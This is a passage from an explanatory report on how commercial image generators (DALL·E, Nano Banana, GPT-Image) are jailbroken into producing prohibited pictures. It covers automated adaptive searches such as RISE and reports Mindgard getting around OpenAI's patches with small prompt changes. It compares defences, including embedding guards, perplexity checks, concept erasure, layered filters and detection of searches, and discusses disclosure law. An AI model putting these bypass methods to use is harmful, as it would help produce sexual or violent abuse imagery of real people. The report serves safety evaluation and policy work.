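Without the human review, the rate for DALL·E 3 would have been 24% instead of 13%. People confirmed 55% of the prompts that Gemini had flagged in that stage and 44% in the first stage, although Gemini's precision on the labelled set was 0.67. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first two are shares of prompts and the precision is a share of pictures, but the gap suggests that precision measured on one set of pictures may not hold on another.

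In the other four categories, Gemini flagged too many pictures for people to check them all, so the team multiplied the share of prompts it had flagged by its precision on a labelled sample from the same category and service. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, for example, Gemini flagged 54.9% of prompts and its precision was 0.38, which gives an adjusted rate of 20.9%.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
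| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

Many of these rates are far above the headline figure of 13%, so that figure isn't an upper limit for the services as a whole. The ranking of the services also changes with the category. DALL·E 3 had the highest confirmed nudity rate of the three but by far the lowest self-injury rate, which is the only figure in the table that people verified in full. A company could make its service look better than a competitor's by choosing which category to publish.

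The estimates are rough. Annotators often disagreed, because a red liquid, for example, may be blood or paint depending on the rest of the scene. For hate and suicide on the two newer services, one person labelled 60 pictures per run, and the precision estimate used only 30 of them. The comparison between services is also uneven, because the team used a different language model to write the prompts for self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3.

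White Circle sells AI security, so it benefits if commercial filters seem weak and if earlier searches look poor beside its own. Its employees ran the tests and labelled the pictures, and outsiders can't check the labels because the unsafe images remain private. However, the company counted only explicit violations that people had confirmed, which lowered its own rates along with everyone else's. I trust the broad result, that a determined search can get prohibited pictures from all of these services, more than the exact percentages.

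### Why benchmarks give different numbers

Other tests of commercial models give rates that look incompatible with White Circle's. On the T2ISafety benchmark, XSafeAI found safe rates of 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, so 48% and 60% of their results were unsafe. RISE's figure for nudity on Nano Banana 2 was 9.47%.

These figures measure different things. Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 are different models, and T2ISafety covers several kinds of harm. Both models in XSafeAI's test did especially badly on violent and disturbing content, and RISE's rates for self-injury and violence on Nano Banana 2 were also much higher than its rate for nudity. The benchmark's result may therefore reflect its mixture of categories more than the difficulty of defeating a nudity filter.

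A benchmark with fixed prompts gives every model the same test. JailbreakDiffBench, which Kharlapenko and colleagues cite as related work, is one attempt to compare jailbreaks of image generators systematically. But a fixed set can become outdated when companies block its prompts, as the results for DREAM's published prompts suggest. An adaptive search can look for new weaknesses, though its success depends on the search method and chance as well as on the service. Neither kind of test estimates how often ordinary users see prohibited pictures.

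### Why did newer models do worse?

White Circle later tested newer models from both companies. Attempts succeeded 20.7% of the time against Google's Nano Banana 2.1, compared with 9.5% for Nano Banana 2, according to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, which relays a report by Startup Fortune. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare was 7.8%, up from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. As before, an attempt counted as successful if at least one of three images broke the nudity rules.

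If these tests also used about 500 prompts each, both increases are too large for the choice of prompts alone to explain. Differences between searches are harder to rule out, because RISE can start a search with approaches that worked on another model, so a later test could reuse what worked in an earlier one. A fair comparison would run the same search from scratch on both models at about the same time, and repeat it.

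White Circle's study doesn't establish why the newer models did worse, according to EURweb, which mentions changes in image generation or content moderation as possible causes. The success rate can rise even if the filters haven't become weaker. Suppose 10% of a search's prompts get past the filters on both an older and a newer model. If the older model draws the prohibited content for 33% of those prompts, the success rate is 3.3%. If the newer one follows descriptions more closely and draws it for 78%, the rate is 7.8%.

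This would fit OpenAI's account of adding safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5, but a weaker filter could produce the same increase. A tester would need to know how many prompts each model's filters blocked, and what the models drew for the rest, to tell the two explanations apart. OpenAI and Google can see this in their own records.

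## Which defences make a search fail or cost more?

A defence can lower the chance that a query succeeds or raise the cost of each query. If each query costs c and independently succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of the first success is c/p, so halving p and doubling c both double it. The two changes can affect ordinary customers very differently, however, and a defence that stops every search by refusing most requests is useless to a company. A good test therefore measures both how many violations a defence stops and how many legitimate requests it spoils.

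### Guards that read the generator's text embeddings

Many image generators use a text encoder to turn the prompt into embeddings that guide image generation. A word list checks the prompt's spelling, but a guard can check its embeddings instead. The idea is that any prompt that makes the model draw a cat must have something cat-like in its embeddings, whatever words it uses.

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, kept the list of banned concepts but compared meanings instead of spellings. For each concept c on the list, a small trained layer weighs the words of the prompt by how much they matter to that concept. If the concept is "cat", the word "cat" in "a cat asleep on a sofa" should count for nearly everything. The layer then produces one embedding for the concept, h(c), and one for the prompt as it relates to that concept, h(p, c). The guard blocks the prompt if, for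 any concept on the list,

1 − cos(h(c), h(p, c)) < γ,

where γ is a threshold. The company can add a concept to the list without retraining the guard.

To train the layer, the team had a language model write prompts that contained a banned concept, then rewrite each one with only that concept removed. Each pair differed only in the concept, so the layer had to learn to detect it. Without the harmless versions, the layer's AUROC on prompts that used synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607.

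Half of the test prompts were harmless, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

| How the unsafe prompts expressed the concept | Accuracy of a word list | Accuracy of Latent Guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By name | 80.5% | 86.8% |
| By a synonym | 54.9% | 82.8% |
| By text optimised to mislead a filter | 58.7% | 82.9% |

A general language model scored 76.4% on the synonyms and 86.7% on the optimised text but took 383 milliseconds per prompt. Latent Guard took about one millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts, so a service could run it on every request without a noticeable delay.

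Latent Guard's accuracy fell to 79.4% and 70.1% on two public collections of prompts from other sources, even though Liu and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each. When they removed half of the concepts from its list, accuracy fell further, to 60.0% and 62.9%. Latent Guard can handle unexpected wording, but it still relies on someone to list the concepts it should block.

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn the same embeddings back into ordinary language. A word list and a classifier then check the translation, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). A moderator can read the translation, which makes a refusal easier to explain than one based on the distance between two lists of numbers. Yang and colleagues reported that GuardT2I did much better than the moderation tools of OpenAI and Microsoft.

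In a later comparison, *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), GuardT2I blocked far more sexual prompts than OpenAI's or Microsoft's tools but also refused many harmless ones. On two collections of fluent prompts for sexual images, it missed about 26%, compared with 91% to 97% for OpenAI's tool and 82% to 83% for Microsoft's. But it accepted only 27% of the harmless captions in one collection and 52% in another, while OpenAI's tool accepted 99% of both. Refusing that many legitimate requests would be impractical for a public service. Qi and colleagues were testing a rival to their own guard, however, and a different threshold might have given GuardT2I a better balance.

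The guard SafeGuider checks a prompt using only the embedding of the end marker, which the text encoder adds to every prompt. This embedding gathers information from all the words before it. A small neural network turns it into a safety score between 0 and 1, and prompts that score above 0.5 pass. For the others, SafeGuider searches for a subset of the prompt's words that scores at least 0.8 and stays similar to the original prompt. The user then gets a picture generated from those words instead of a refusal.

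SafeGuider missed at most 5.48% of the unsafe prompts in any test collection, and it wrongly flagged 0.70% and 0.15% of the harmless captions. It may not do this well in real use, because Qi and colleagues assumed that every prompt in their unsafe collections was unsafe, including those from I2P. Jin, Weng and colleagues had people relabel I2P for *JailbreakDiffBench*, and 36.3% of its prompts turned out to be harmless or irrelevant to image safety. SafeGuider flagged 98.6% of the I2P prompts on non-sexual themes, so unless Qi and colleagues had already removed the harmless ones, it must have flagged many prompts that a person would have accepted.

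One possible explanation is that SafeGuider partly learned to recognise a style of writing. All the harmless prompts in its training and tests were photograph captions, whereas people wrote the I2P prompts for image generators. The same labels would also make OpenAI's tool look worse than it is, because the test counts a miss whenever the tool correctly accepts a harmless I2P prompt. Qi and colleagues also counted an attack on a text filter as successful if the prompt got through, whether or not a prohibited picture followed.

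### Perplexity checks

Some automated searches change characters or fragments of words rather than writing sentences, and the prompts they produce can look like accidental typing. A perplexity check detects such prompts by measuring how unlikely the text is under a language model.

The language model reads the prompt from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If the N words have probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

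PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose the words of "The train was late" have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2. Their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is 0.001^(−1/4), or 5.6. If the last word is "xqv" instead, with a probability of 0.00002, the product falls to 0.0000001 and the perplexity rises to 56. A check with a threshold of 30 would accept the first sentence and block the second.

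Perplexity measures how predictable a prompt's words are, so a fluent request for a prohibited picture can score as low as a harmless one. Language models write by choosing probable words, so a search run by LLM agents will rarely trigger a perplexity filter. Some legitimate users will trigger it, because unusual names, product codes, misspellings and bare lists of style words are hard to predict.

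The results of JailbreakDiffBench fit this account, although its text filter was the language model GPT-4o-mini rather than a perplexity check. Jin and colleagues tested five published attack methods against a text filter followed by an image filter. At most 0.75% of prompts from a method that produces garbled text got past both filters, which the team attributes to how easily a language model detects the random fragments. For two methods that produce fluent prompts, between 50% and 59% got past both. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini caught 98.5% of a set of garbled prompts and 87.9% of versions without the non-dictionary words, so the garbling made the prompts easier to catch, but most were recognisable without it.

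### Vision-language models as image checks

Jin and colleagues also compared image checks on 5,439 unsafe and 6,000 harmless AI-generated pictures, which people had labelled.

| Image check | Unsafe pictures caught | Harmless pictures blocked | Time per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | Not given |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% | 0.2 seconds |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 12.6 seconds |
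| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 0.1 seconds |
| Microsoft Azure's moderation tool | 21.4% | 0.1% | Not given |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 4.0% | 0.3% | Not given |

Using a vision-language model won't necessarily improve a company's image check. GPT-4o did far better than Multihead Detector and Q16, the classifiers built on CLIP embeddings, but LlavaGuard, also a vision-language model, caught fewer unsafe pictures than Multihead Detector and took about 60 times as long.

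The commercial moderation tools scored low partly because the test was broad. Jin and colleagues took their unsafe pictures from prompts in nine categories, including disinformation and copyright infringement, which a tool built for nudity and violence wouldn't detect. The tools also seem to be set to avoid false alarms.

That choice is easy to understand at the scale of a large service. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) gives a figure of 4 billion images a week across its products. A check that wrongly blocked 2.9% of them would withhold 116 million harmless images a week, compared with 4.8 million at Azure's rate of 0.12%.

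### Removing a concept from the generator

A company can also change the generator so that it no longer draws a particular thing, which Wei and colleagues call concept negation. A model that can't draw cats will return a fox or an empty sofa even when the prompt gets past every filter.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method by Gandikota and colleagues, does this by changing the matrices that pass information from the text to the picture. If W is the old matrix, UCE looks for a new matrix V that makes the following sum as small as possible:

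Σ |Vc − Wc*|² + Σ |Vk − Wk|².

The first sum covers each concept to remove, c, which should now have the effect that a harmless substitute, c*, had before the edit. The second sum covers each concept to keep, k, whose effect should stay the same. The best V has an exact formula, so the edit needs no further training on pictures.

To illustrate the edit, suppose each word is represented by two numbers. "Cat" is (1, 0), "lamp" is (0, 1), and the old matrix passes both numbers on unchanged. To make "cat" have no effect and leave "lamp" alone, the new matrix sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. This changes "kitten" from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6), which removes its cat-like part as well. It also changes "tabby-patterned cushion" from (0.3, 0.9) to (0, 0.9), so the cushion loses some information too. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a concept can still affect the picture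 through directions that the edit didn't change.

SafeGen changes the layers that relate parts of the picture to one another. These layers don't read the text, so in principle the wording of a prompt should matter less. Qi and colleagues tested SafeGen and two other changes to the generator on six collections of unsafe prompts. They generated three pictures per prompt and checked them for nudity with NudeNet.

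| Change to the generator | Unsafe results across the six collections | Match between harmless prompts and pictures (CLIP score) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not given | 27.52 |
| SafeGen | 14% to 70% | 27.32 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 21% to 85% | 26.56 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | 33% to 100% | 26.07 |

SafeGen had little effect on ordinary pictures, so legitimate users lose little from it. Its protection varied across the six collections, although all of them contained prompts for sexual content, which SafeGen is designed to suppress. NudeNet misses many violations, so the true rates may be higher. On one collection, NudeNet detected 24% more nudity in the output of Safe Latent Diffusion than in that of the unaltered model.

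Developers can act earlier by leaving unwanted pictures out of the training data. OpenAI uses safety classifiers to reduce explicit material in its image models' training data, including sexual content involving minors. A model trained on filtered data may still be able to draw such things by combining what it learned from other pictures. Qi and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion 2.1 remained open to attack even though its developers had filtered its training data.

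### The arithmetic of layers

Since every defence misses something, companies use several. The chance that two filters both miss a violation is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose each filter misses 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 10% of what the first let through, and together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the second misses half of what the first missed, they miss 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. A company that tests each filter separately can't tell these cases apart, because both filters still miss 10% on their own. Out of 1,000 violations, the second case looks like this:

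| | Second filter catches | Second filter misses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First filter catches | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| First filter misses | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The difference between the two pairs of filters is large for someone who can keep trying. If every prompt would produce a prohibited picture unless a filter stopped it, and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries would be 18% against the first pair and 64% against the second.

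Filters that share training data or embeddings tend to make the same errors, but even two filters with nothing in common can fail together, because some violations are hard for any filter to recognise. Suppose 90% of violations are easy and each filter misses 2% of them, while 10% are hard and each filter misses 82% of those. Each filter then misses 10% overall:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10.

Even if the errors are independent within each group, the share that both filters miss is

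0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068,

or almost 7%, instead of 1%.

A guided search makes this worse because it generates new prompts from successful ones, so the new prompts are likely to come from the hard group too. In that group, both filters miss 0.82², or 67%, of violations. A pair of filters that stops 93% of an ordinary sample may therefore stop only a third of the violating prompts a search sends after it finds a weakness. Layers work best when they check different things, such as the prompt and the image, and when the company measures their errors on the same violations.

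In one JailbreakDiffBench test, Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check prompts and Multihead Detector to check pictures. They tried five attack methods on several open image models, using 400 prohibited requests. For every combination they reported, people confirmed harmful pictures for at most 8.25% of the requests. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the fluent methods got 57% of its prompts past both filters, but only about one in seven of those (8% of all its prompts) produced a picture that people judged harmful. Most of the others had lost the prohibited content. The published comparison has no run without filters, so it doesn't show how much of the protection came from the filters and how much from the failure of the prompts.

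Using both defences together probably meant refusing many legitimate requests. In the separate tests, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 13.8% of harmless prompts, and Multihead Detector blocked 4.2% of harmless pictures. If these errors are independent, the two together would refuse about one legitimate request in six.

The same tests suggest that pairing OpenAI's moderation tool with GPT-4o as the image check would work better. The moderation tool caught only 43.8% of unsafe prompts, but it wrongly flagged just 0.14% of harmless ones. The figures below come from multiplying the separate results as if the errors were independent, so the true share of misses is probably higher for both pairs.

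| Text check and image check | Violations that both miss | Legitimate requests that either blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini and Multihead Detector | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool and GPT-4o | 7.6% | 3.0% |

On these figures, a lenient text check with a strong image check stops as many violations and spoils about a sixth as many legitimate requests. It takes more computing, because the company has to generate more pictures that it then withholds, and run a large model on every picture. A more capable text check doesn't solve the problem by itself. GPT-4o caught 90.8% of unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged 54.8% of harmless ones. When Jin and colleagues gave it examples of correct decisions, it wrongly flagged only 28.7% of harmless prompts but caught fewer of the unsafe ones, 86.7%.

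### What OpenAI reports about its own layers

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives results for the whole sequence of safeguards. Besides checking prompts and finished pictures, OpenAI analyses uploaded pictures together with the instructions for editing them. This matters for abuse like that on Grok, where the photograph may be harmless and the violation comes only from the requested edit.

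OpenAI tested two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, on prompts it had written to produce prohibited images. For Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts produced a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a prohibited image that a user would have seen. The last figure varied by category.

| Prohibited pictures that would have reached the user | Sunburst | Flare | ChatGPT Images 2.0 |
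| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All categories | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |

None of the differences between the new models and the old one is statistically significant, so the test doesn't show that the new safeguards let fewer prohibited pictures through.

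The categories also depend on different layers of defence. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content, and Sunburst produced safe pictures for 10.4%. For hate, the safeguards blocked 11.9%, and Sunburst produced safe pictures for 87.7%. The model may have toned down the hateful requests, or the prompts may have been weaker. OpenAI's automated labels may also have missed some hateful pictures, since even people often disagree about what is hateful. OpenAI warns that the labels may contain errors.

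OpenAI's figure for sexual content on Flare is 1.04%, much lower than the 7.8% of attempts in which White Circle's search for nudity succeeded. Part of the gap arises because each White Circle attempt produced three pictures. If the three were independent, 7.8% per attempt would be about 2.7% per picture. The rest could come from differences in the judges, the settings or the type of test, since OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts and White Circle's search could adjust after failed attempts. OpenAI also found a lower rate for Flare than for the older model, whereas White Circle found a higher one.

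OpenAI has since released Images 2.6. OpenAI's index of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, lists a separate system card for that release and another for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. Since Images 2.5, OpenAI has also put Google DeepMind's invisible SynthID watermark in its pictures, along with metadata that records where they came from. The watermark and metadata can help a platform or an investigator trace a picture afterwards, but they don't stop a search.

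### Detecting the search itself

All of these defences judge one request at a time, but a search consists of many related requests. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, proposed looking for this pattern in attacks on image classifiers, where an attacker typically submits a long series of nearly identical pictures. The service stores a short numerical description of each recent query from an account. When a new query arrives, the service averages its distances from the most similar stored queries and flags the account if the average is unusually small.

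Blacklight, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, extends the idea by comparing compact fingerprints of queries from all accounts, so it doesn't depend on an attacker using only one. Feng and colleagues tested several such systems in 2023 and found that attackers who knew about the defence and adapted to it could still succeed.

Detecting a search by the similarity of its requests works less well for image generators because legitimate customers also send many similar requests. A designer working on a poster may change the colour of a lamp twenty times. Similarity between prompts is therefore weak evidence of misuse, and a service would do better to combine it with other signals, such as the number of blocked requests.

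Even counting refusals per account can flag ordinary users by mistake. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts that each send 100 requests a week, and it flags any account with 10 or more refusals in a week. If each request from an ordinary user has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly refused, that user has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of being flagged in a given week, and the service would wrongly flag about 340 accounts a week.

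Suppose that 10,000 of the accounts belong to medical illustrators, crime novelists and others whose legitimate work resembles prohibited content, and that the filters refuse 10% of their requests. Each account has a 55% chance of reaching 10 refusals, which adds about 5,500 false flags. If another 1,000 accounts are running searches and the service flags every one, about 85% of flagged accounts are innocent. Automatic suspension would mostly punish innocent users, so a flag should lead to a review of the account.

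That closer look reduces users' privacy. To link queries, a service has to keep users' prompts, or at least descriptions detailed enough to compare. Linking accounts requires more data, such as payment details or phone numbers. Fingerprints reveal less than full prompts, but a reviewer needs the full prompts to decide whether a customer is a novelist or an abuser. OpenAI describes such a process for biological misuse of its image models. Automated systems and human reviewers look for continuing patterns, and OpenAI suspends the account in some cases.

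Suspending accounts after repeated blocked requests forces a searcher to use more accounts. Suppose a service closes an account after ten blocked requests, and each query independently has a 1% chance of success. One account then gives a 9.6% chance of success, and a searcher would need about ten accounts on average. If the chance per query is 5%, as with the pair of filters whose errors overlapped, the searcher would need only two or three. Under the same suspension rule, the better filters make the searcher use about four times as many accounts, so suspension and filtering reinforce each other.

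Rate limits similarly make a search take longer. White Circle allowed its two-stage search 4,000 queries per service. A limit of 100 queries a day would have spread those over 40 days on one account, giving the service's operator time to notice. The limit has to count pictures as well as requests, because ChatGPT Images 2.0 can make several images from a single prompt, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026). Few private users would reach such a limit, but a business that makes product pictures through the API could reach it within an hour. Services can set higher limits for customers whose identity they have verified, though those customers again give up some privacy for access.

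A company can also slow a search by revealing less when it refuses a prompt. Suppose a prompt has to get past two checks, and a random change has a 1 in 20 chance of satisfying each. If refusals identify the check that blocked the prompt, a search can solve the first check, keep that part and then work on the second, which takes 20 + 20 = 40 queries on average. If both refusals look the same, the search has to satisfy both checks at once, which takes 20 × 20 = 400 on average. This is the best case for the company, since real checks overlap and a search can learn from other clues. In Suya and colleagues' experiments, detailed scores didn't always help the attacker, which is another reason not to rely on secrecy. Identical refusals also don't tell honest developers which check blocked a harmless request.

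SafeGuider returns a harmless picture instead of a refusal, which reveals even less to an attacker. A search can't count refusals and has to judge every picture, and automated judges make errors. XSafeAI observed similar behaviour in Google's Nano Banana Pro. A toned-down picture may be more useful than a refusal to a customer whose prompt was merely careless. It may be worse for a medical illustrator, who could take the unexplained absence of a wound for a model error and make another ten queries trying to correct it.

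## How should weaknesses be tested for and disclosed?

A company can repair only the weaknesses it knows about, and outsiders find many of them. In ordinary software security, someone who finds a fault usually reports it privately, gives the company time to fix it (often 90 days) and then publishes. This works well when a programmer can fix the fault by correcting one piece of code. Weaknesses in a safety filter can rarely be fixed that way, so the finder and the company can disagree about whether the company has fixed them.

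### Mindgard's report to OpenAI

Mindgard, a British company that red-teams AI systems, ran into this problem in May and June 2026. IBTimes UK's _OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images_, which relays the BBC's reporting, describes how Mindgard's researchers found an innocent-looking prompt that led ChatGPT to generate graphic violent and sexual images. Mindgard reported it to OpenAI in May and received an automated message. The researchers believe OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, but they got around the block with minor changes. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard said further small changes still worked.

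Both statements can be true, because a new safeguard can stop most versions of a prompt and miss some. A fix can also block the reported prompts without correcting the underlying weakness. Testing the fix on variants that the company didn't use to design it can reveal this. If Mindgard had 200 variants, it could give OpenAI 100 and keep the rest for testing. A safeguard that blocked 99 of the first hundred but only 60 of the second would be mostly fitted to the examples OpenAI was given. Neither side has published a comparison like this, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's changes achieved.

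The sequence also doesn't prove that the BBC's enquiry caused the final fix, since OpenAI may already have been working on it. But a researcher who receives only an automated reply can't tell whether the company is working on a fix, and has a reason to go to a journalist.

Earlier in the year, Mindgard had reported a related weakness that allowed sexualised images of both fictitious and real people. According to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), Mindgard discovered the weakness on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published 22 days later, on 19 February. OpenAI said it had dealt with Mindgard's earlier findings on nude deepfakes, but the researchers again said that another method still worked.

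A private report to one company also leaves its competitors uninformed. In July, Axios's *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard had found the same weakness in Grok. Grok refused Axios's own attempts, so either the weakness was intermittent or something had changed. Still, if a prompt can work on two companies' services, researchers may have good reason to tell the whole industry at once. But the more people they tell, the closer the report comes to being public.

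### Should researchers publish their attack tools?

Researchers who favour publishing the code argue that nobody can check a claimed success rate or fix unless they can repeat the test. White Circle had to rerun earlier methods to show that their reported success rates were inflated, and its result was less certain where the original code was missing. A working search is also more useful to a company than a list of prompts, because the company can generate new variants after each change to its filters.

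The argument against publishing the code is that abusers can use it too. Writing an automated search takes skill, but running someone else's may take very little. RISE, White Circle's search, also doesn't need expensive models. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, its attacking component is a version of Qwen, a language model that anyone can download. A large company may be able to respond within days of a release, but a small one may not have staff to read the paper.

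Dong and colleagues put JailFuzzer's code online. White Circle plans to withhold RISE's prompts and the strategies that its search discovered, but to release the test pipeline so that companies can reproduce the tests and strengthen their safeguards.

Anyone with the pipeline could try to rediscover the prompts White Circle withheld. At the prices quoted earlier for OpenAI's model, the 4,000 queries RISE was allowed per service would cost between $160 and $1,400, which a determined abuser could afford. Withholding the prompts still helps, because someone with a working prompt needs only a few queries and looks like any other customer, while a full search is easier to detect if the company looks for long series of related requests.

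Published prompts also lose value as tests. The prompts released with DREAM almost never worked when White Circle tried them on OpenAI's models, so a company would learn little from passing a test made of them. The prompts may remain useful to abusers for longer, since smaller services don't necessarily block what OpenAI blocks. On this evidence, releasing search code is easier to justify than releasing the prompts it finds, at least until companies have had time to respond.

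White Circle also shared its results with some AI companies before publication, through mutual contacts. A researcher without such contacts would have had to use the companies' public reporting channels, as Mindgard did.

### Tests that would break the law

Testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children can be a legal problem even before there is a weakness to disclose. In the UK it is illegal to make, possess or distribute such images, including AI-generated ones. A tester who asks a service for them and gets them may therefore have committed a crime, not just found a weakness as they would have with adult nudity.

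Careful testing doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a company wants to show that its service produces an illegal picture in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no illegal picture in 3,000 attempts would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 5%.

If 1 in 1,000 attempts produces an illegal picture, a test of 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of producing at least one. A test of that size that produces none is therefore good evidence that the rate is lower. But if the weakness exists, running a test large enough to reveal it is likely to break the law.

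Testers can instead measure something lawful, such as how often a service generates adult nudity, but that is weak evidence about any stricter safeguards that apply only to children. Testers also cannot fully control what a model generates. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said its researchers might have obtained even more troubling images if they had continued. Axios reports that he also raised the legal risk of testing further.

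The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing to prevent creation of child sex abuse images* reported in November 2025 that British law prevented developers from testing whether their models could create such images. The government proposed a change that would let it designate testers, which could include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation. The testers could also check whether models have protections against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. A group of experts would help design precautions against leaks.

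The proposal became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but testers can't rely on the testing defence until the Secretary of State makes regulations. The government's factsheet on the Act describes the defence as a power for the Secretary of State to let relevant organisations hold image generators made for child abuse, for purposes such as finding out what those models can do. The regulations can protect authorised testers from prosecution under a list of offences. According to the Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), ministers can amend that list as the law changes, and the governments of Scotland and Northern Ireland wanted the defence to apply there too.

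The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, as the law firm DWF explains in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August, the official text still listed the new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a child abuse image generator as not in force. The offence will carry a maximum sentence of five years in prison, and directors who consent to it will be personally liable as well as their company.

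The new offence has its own defences, including one for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A tester might qualify, but would have to prove it after being charged, which makes the defence a poor basis for planning a test. Ofcom has a separate defence for its online safety work.

According to the factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise models to produce abuse images, not AI developers in general. But the offence could also affect the publication of attack tools. The Act covers any "thing" made or adapted for creating such images or for "facilitating" their creation, and a thing can be a program or information in electronic form. A search tool or prompt collection designed to obtain abuse imagery might therefore count, but a general tool like RISE, which White Circle used to test for other kinds of content, seems much less likely to.

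### What the law requires of operators

An operator's main legal duties concern either what its system can generate or what happens to an image afterwards. The EU's new prohibition, which applies from 2 December 2026, concerns generation. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, it covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without that person's consent. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. It also covers child sexual abuse material, with limited exceptions.

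The provisional deal that EU negotiators reached in May banned tools built to undress people, and also banned companies from putting a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such content, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The first ban alone would not affect most commercial image services, because they weren't built for that purpose. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the final text defines the circumstances the ban covers in more detail than the negotiators' opening positions. The final text also excludes edits that don't expose more of a person's body or change the nature of a sexual act, so brightening an existing picture wouldn't count as manipulation.

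A successful jailbreak doesn't by itself show that a company's safety measures were unreasonable, since every filter misses something. A regulator would presumably want to know how often the safeguards failed, whether the company had tested them, and what it did when someone reported a weakness. The company's own test results and a history like Mindgard's could both become evidence.

The main US federal law on these images, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This duty, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, applies more clearly to a social network than to an image service that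 returns a picture only to the person who requested it.

The UK has adopted both approaches. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists a new offence of making or supplying nudification tools, and a duty on platforms to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. Ofcom has added measures against child abuse material that should apply from early 2027, if Parliament approves them. According to Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, platforms will have to ban users who generate, upload or share such material, and some will have to use automated tools to look for previously unidentified images. Those tools matter for AI-generated images. The usual method, hash matching, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, so it can't detect a newly generated picture until someone finds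 it and adds it to the database.

Removal duties also don't cover pictures that never appear in public. According to Infobae, a study of internet users in the US, Australia and the UK, published by Google in July, found that people share much of the sexual material they make with AI through direct messages or keep it in private cloud storage, where others are less likely to detect it. The image generator's safeguards may be the only ones that can help with those pictures, so it is more important to know whether they work.

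### Should independent tests be compulsory?

Much of the public information about these safeguards comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, designed, ran and scored its own tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5. Nothing suggests that it did so dishonestly, but White Circle's tests pointed to the opposite answer on whether the newer model was safer.

Denis Shilov, White Circle's founder, argues that governments should require independent tests because the companies currently assess their own safety, publish their own results and set their own standards. His company would probably gain customers from such a rule. The NSPCC, a British children's charity without that commercial interest, also wants compulsory testing, at least for child abuse material. The UK scheme, as the government proposed it, would permit tests but not require them, so a company with weak safeguards could decline.

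Some developers already agree to independent testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute works with developers before they release models, and in 2025 it reported that jailbreaks had overcome the safeguards of every system it tested. Voluntary testing can therefore produce unflattering results, but it covers only the companies that agree to it.

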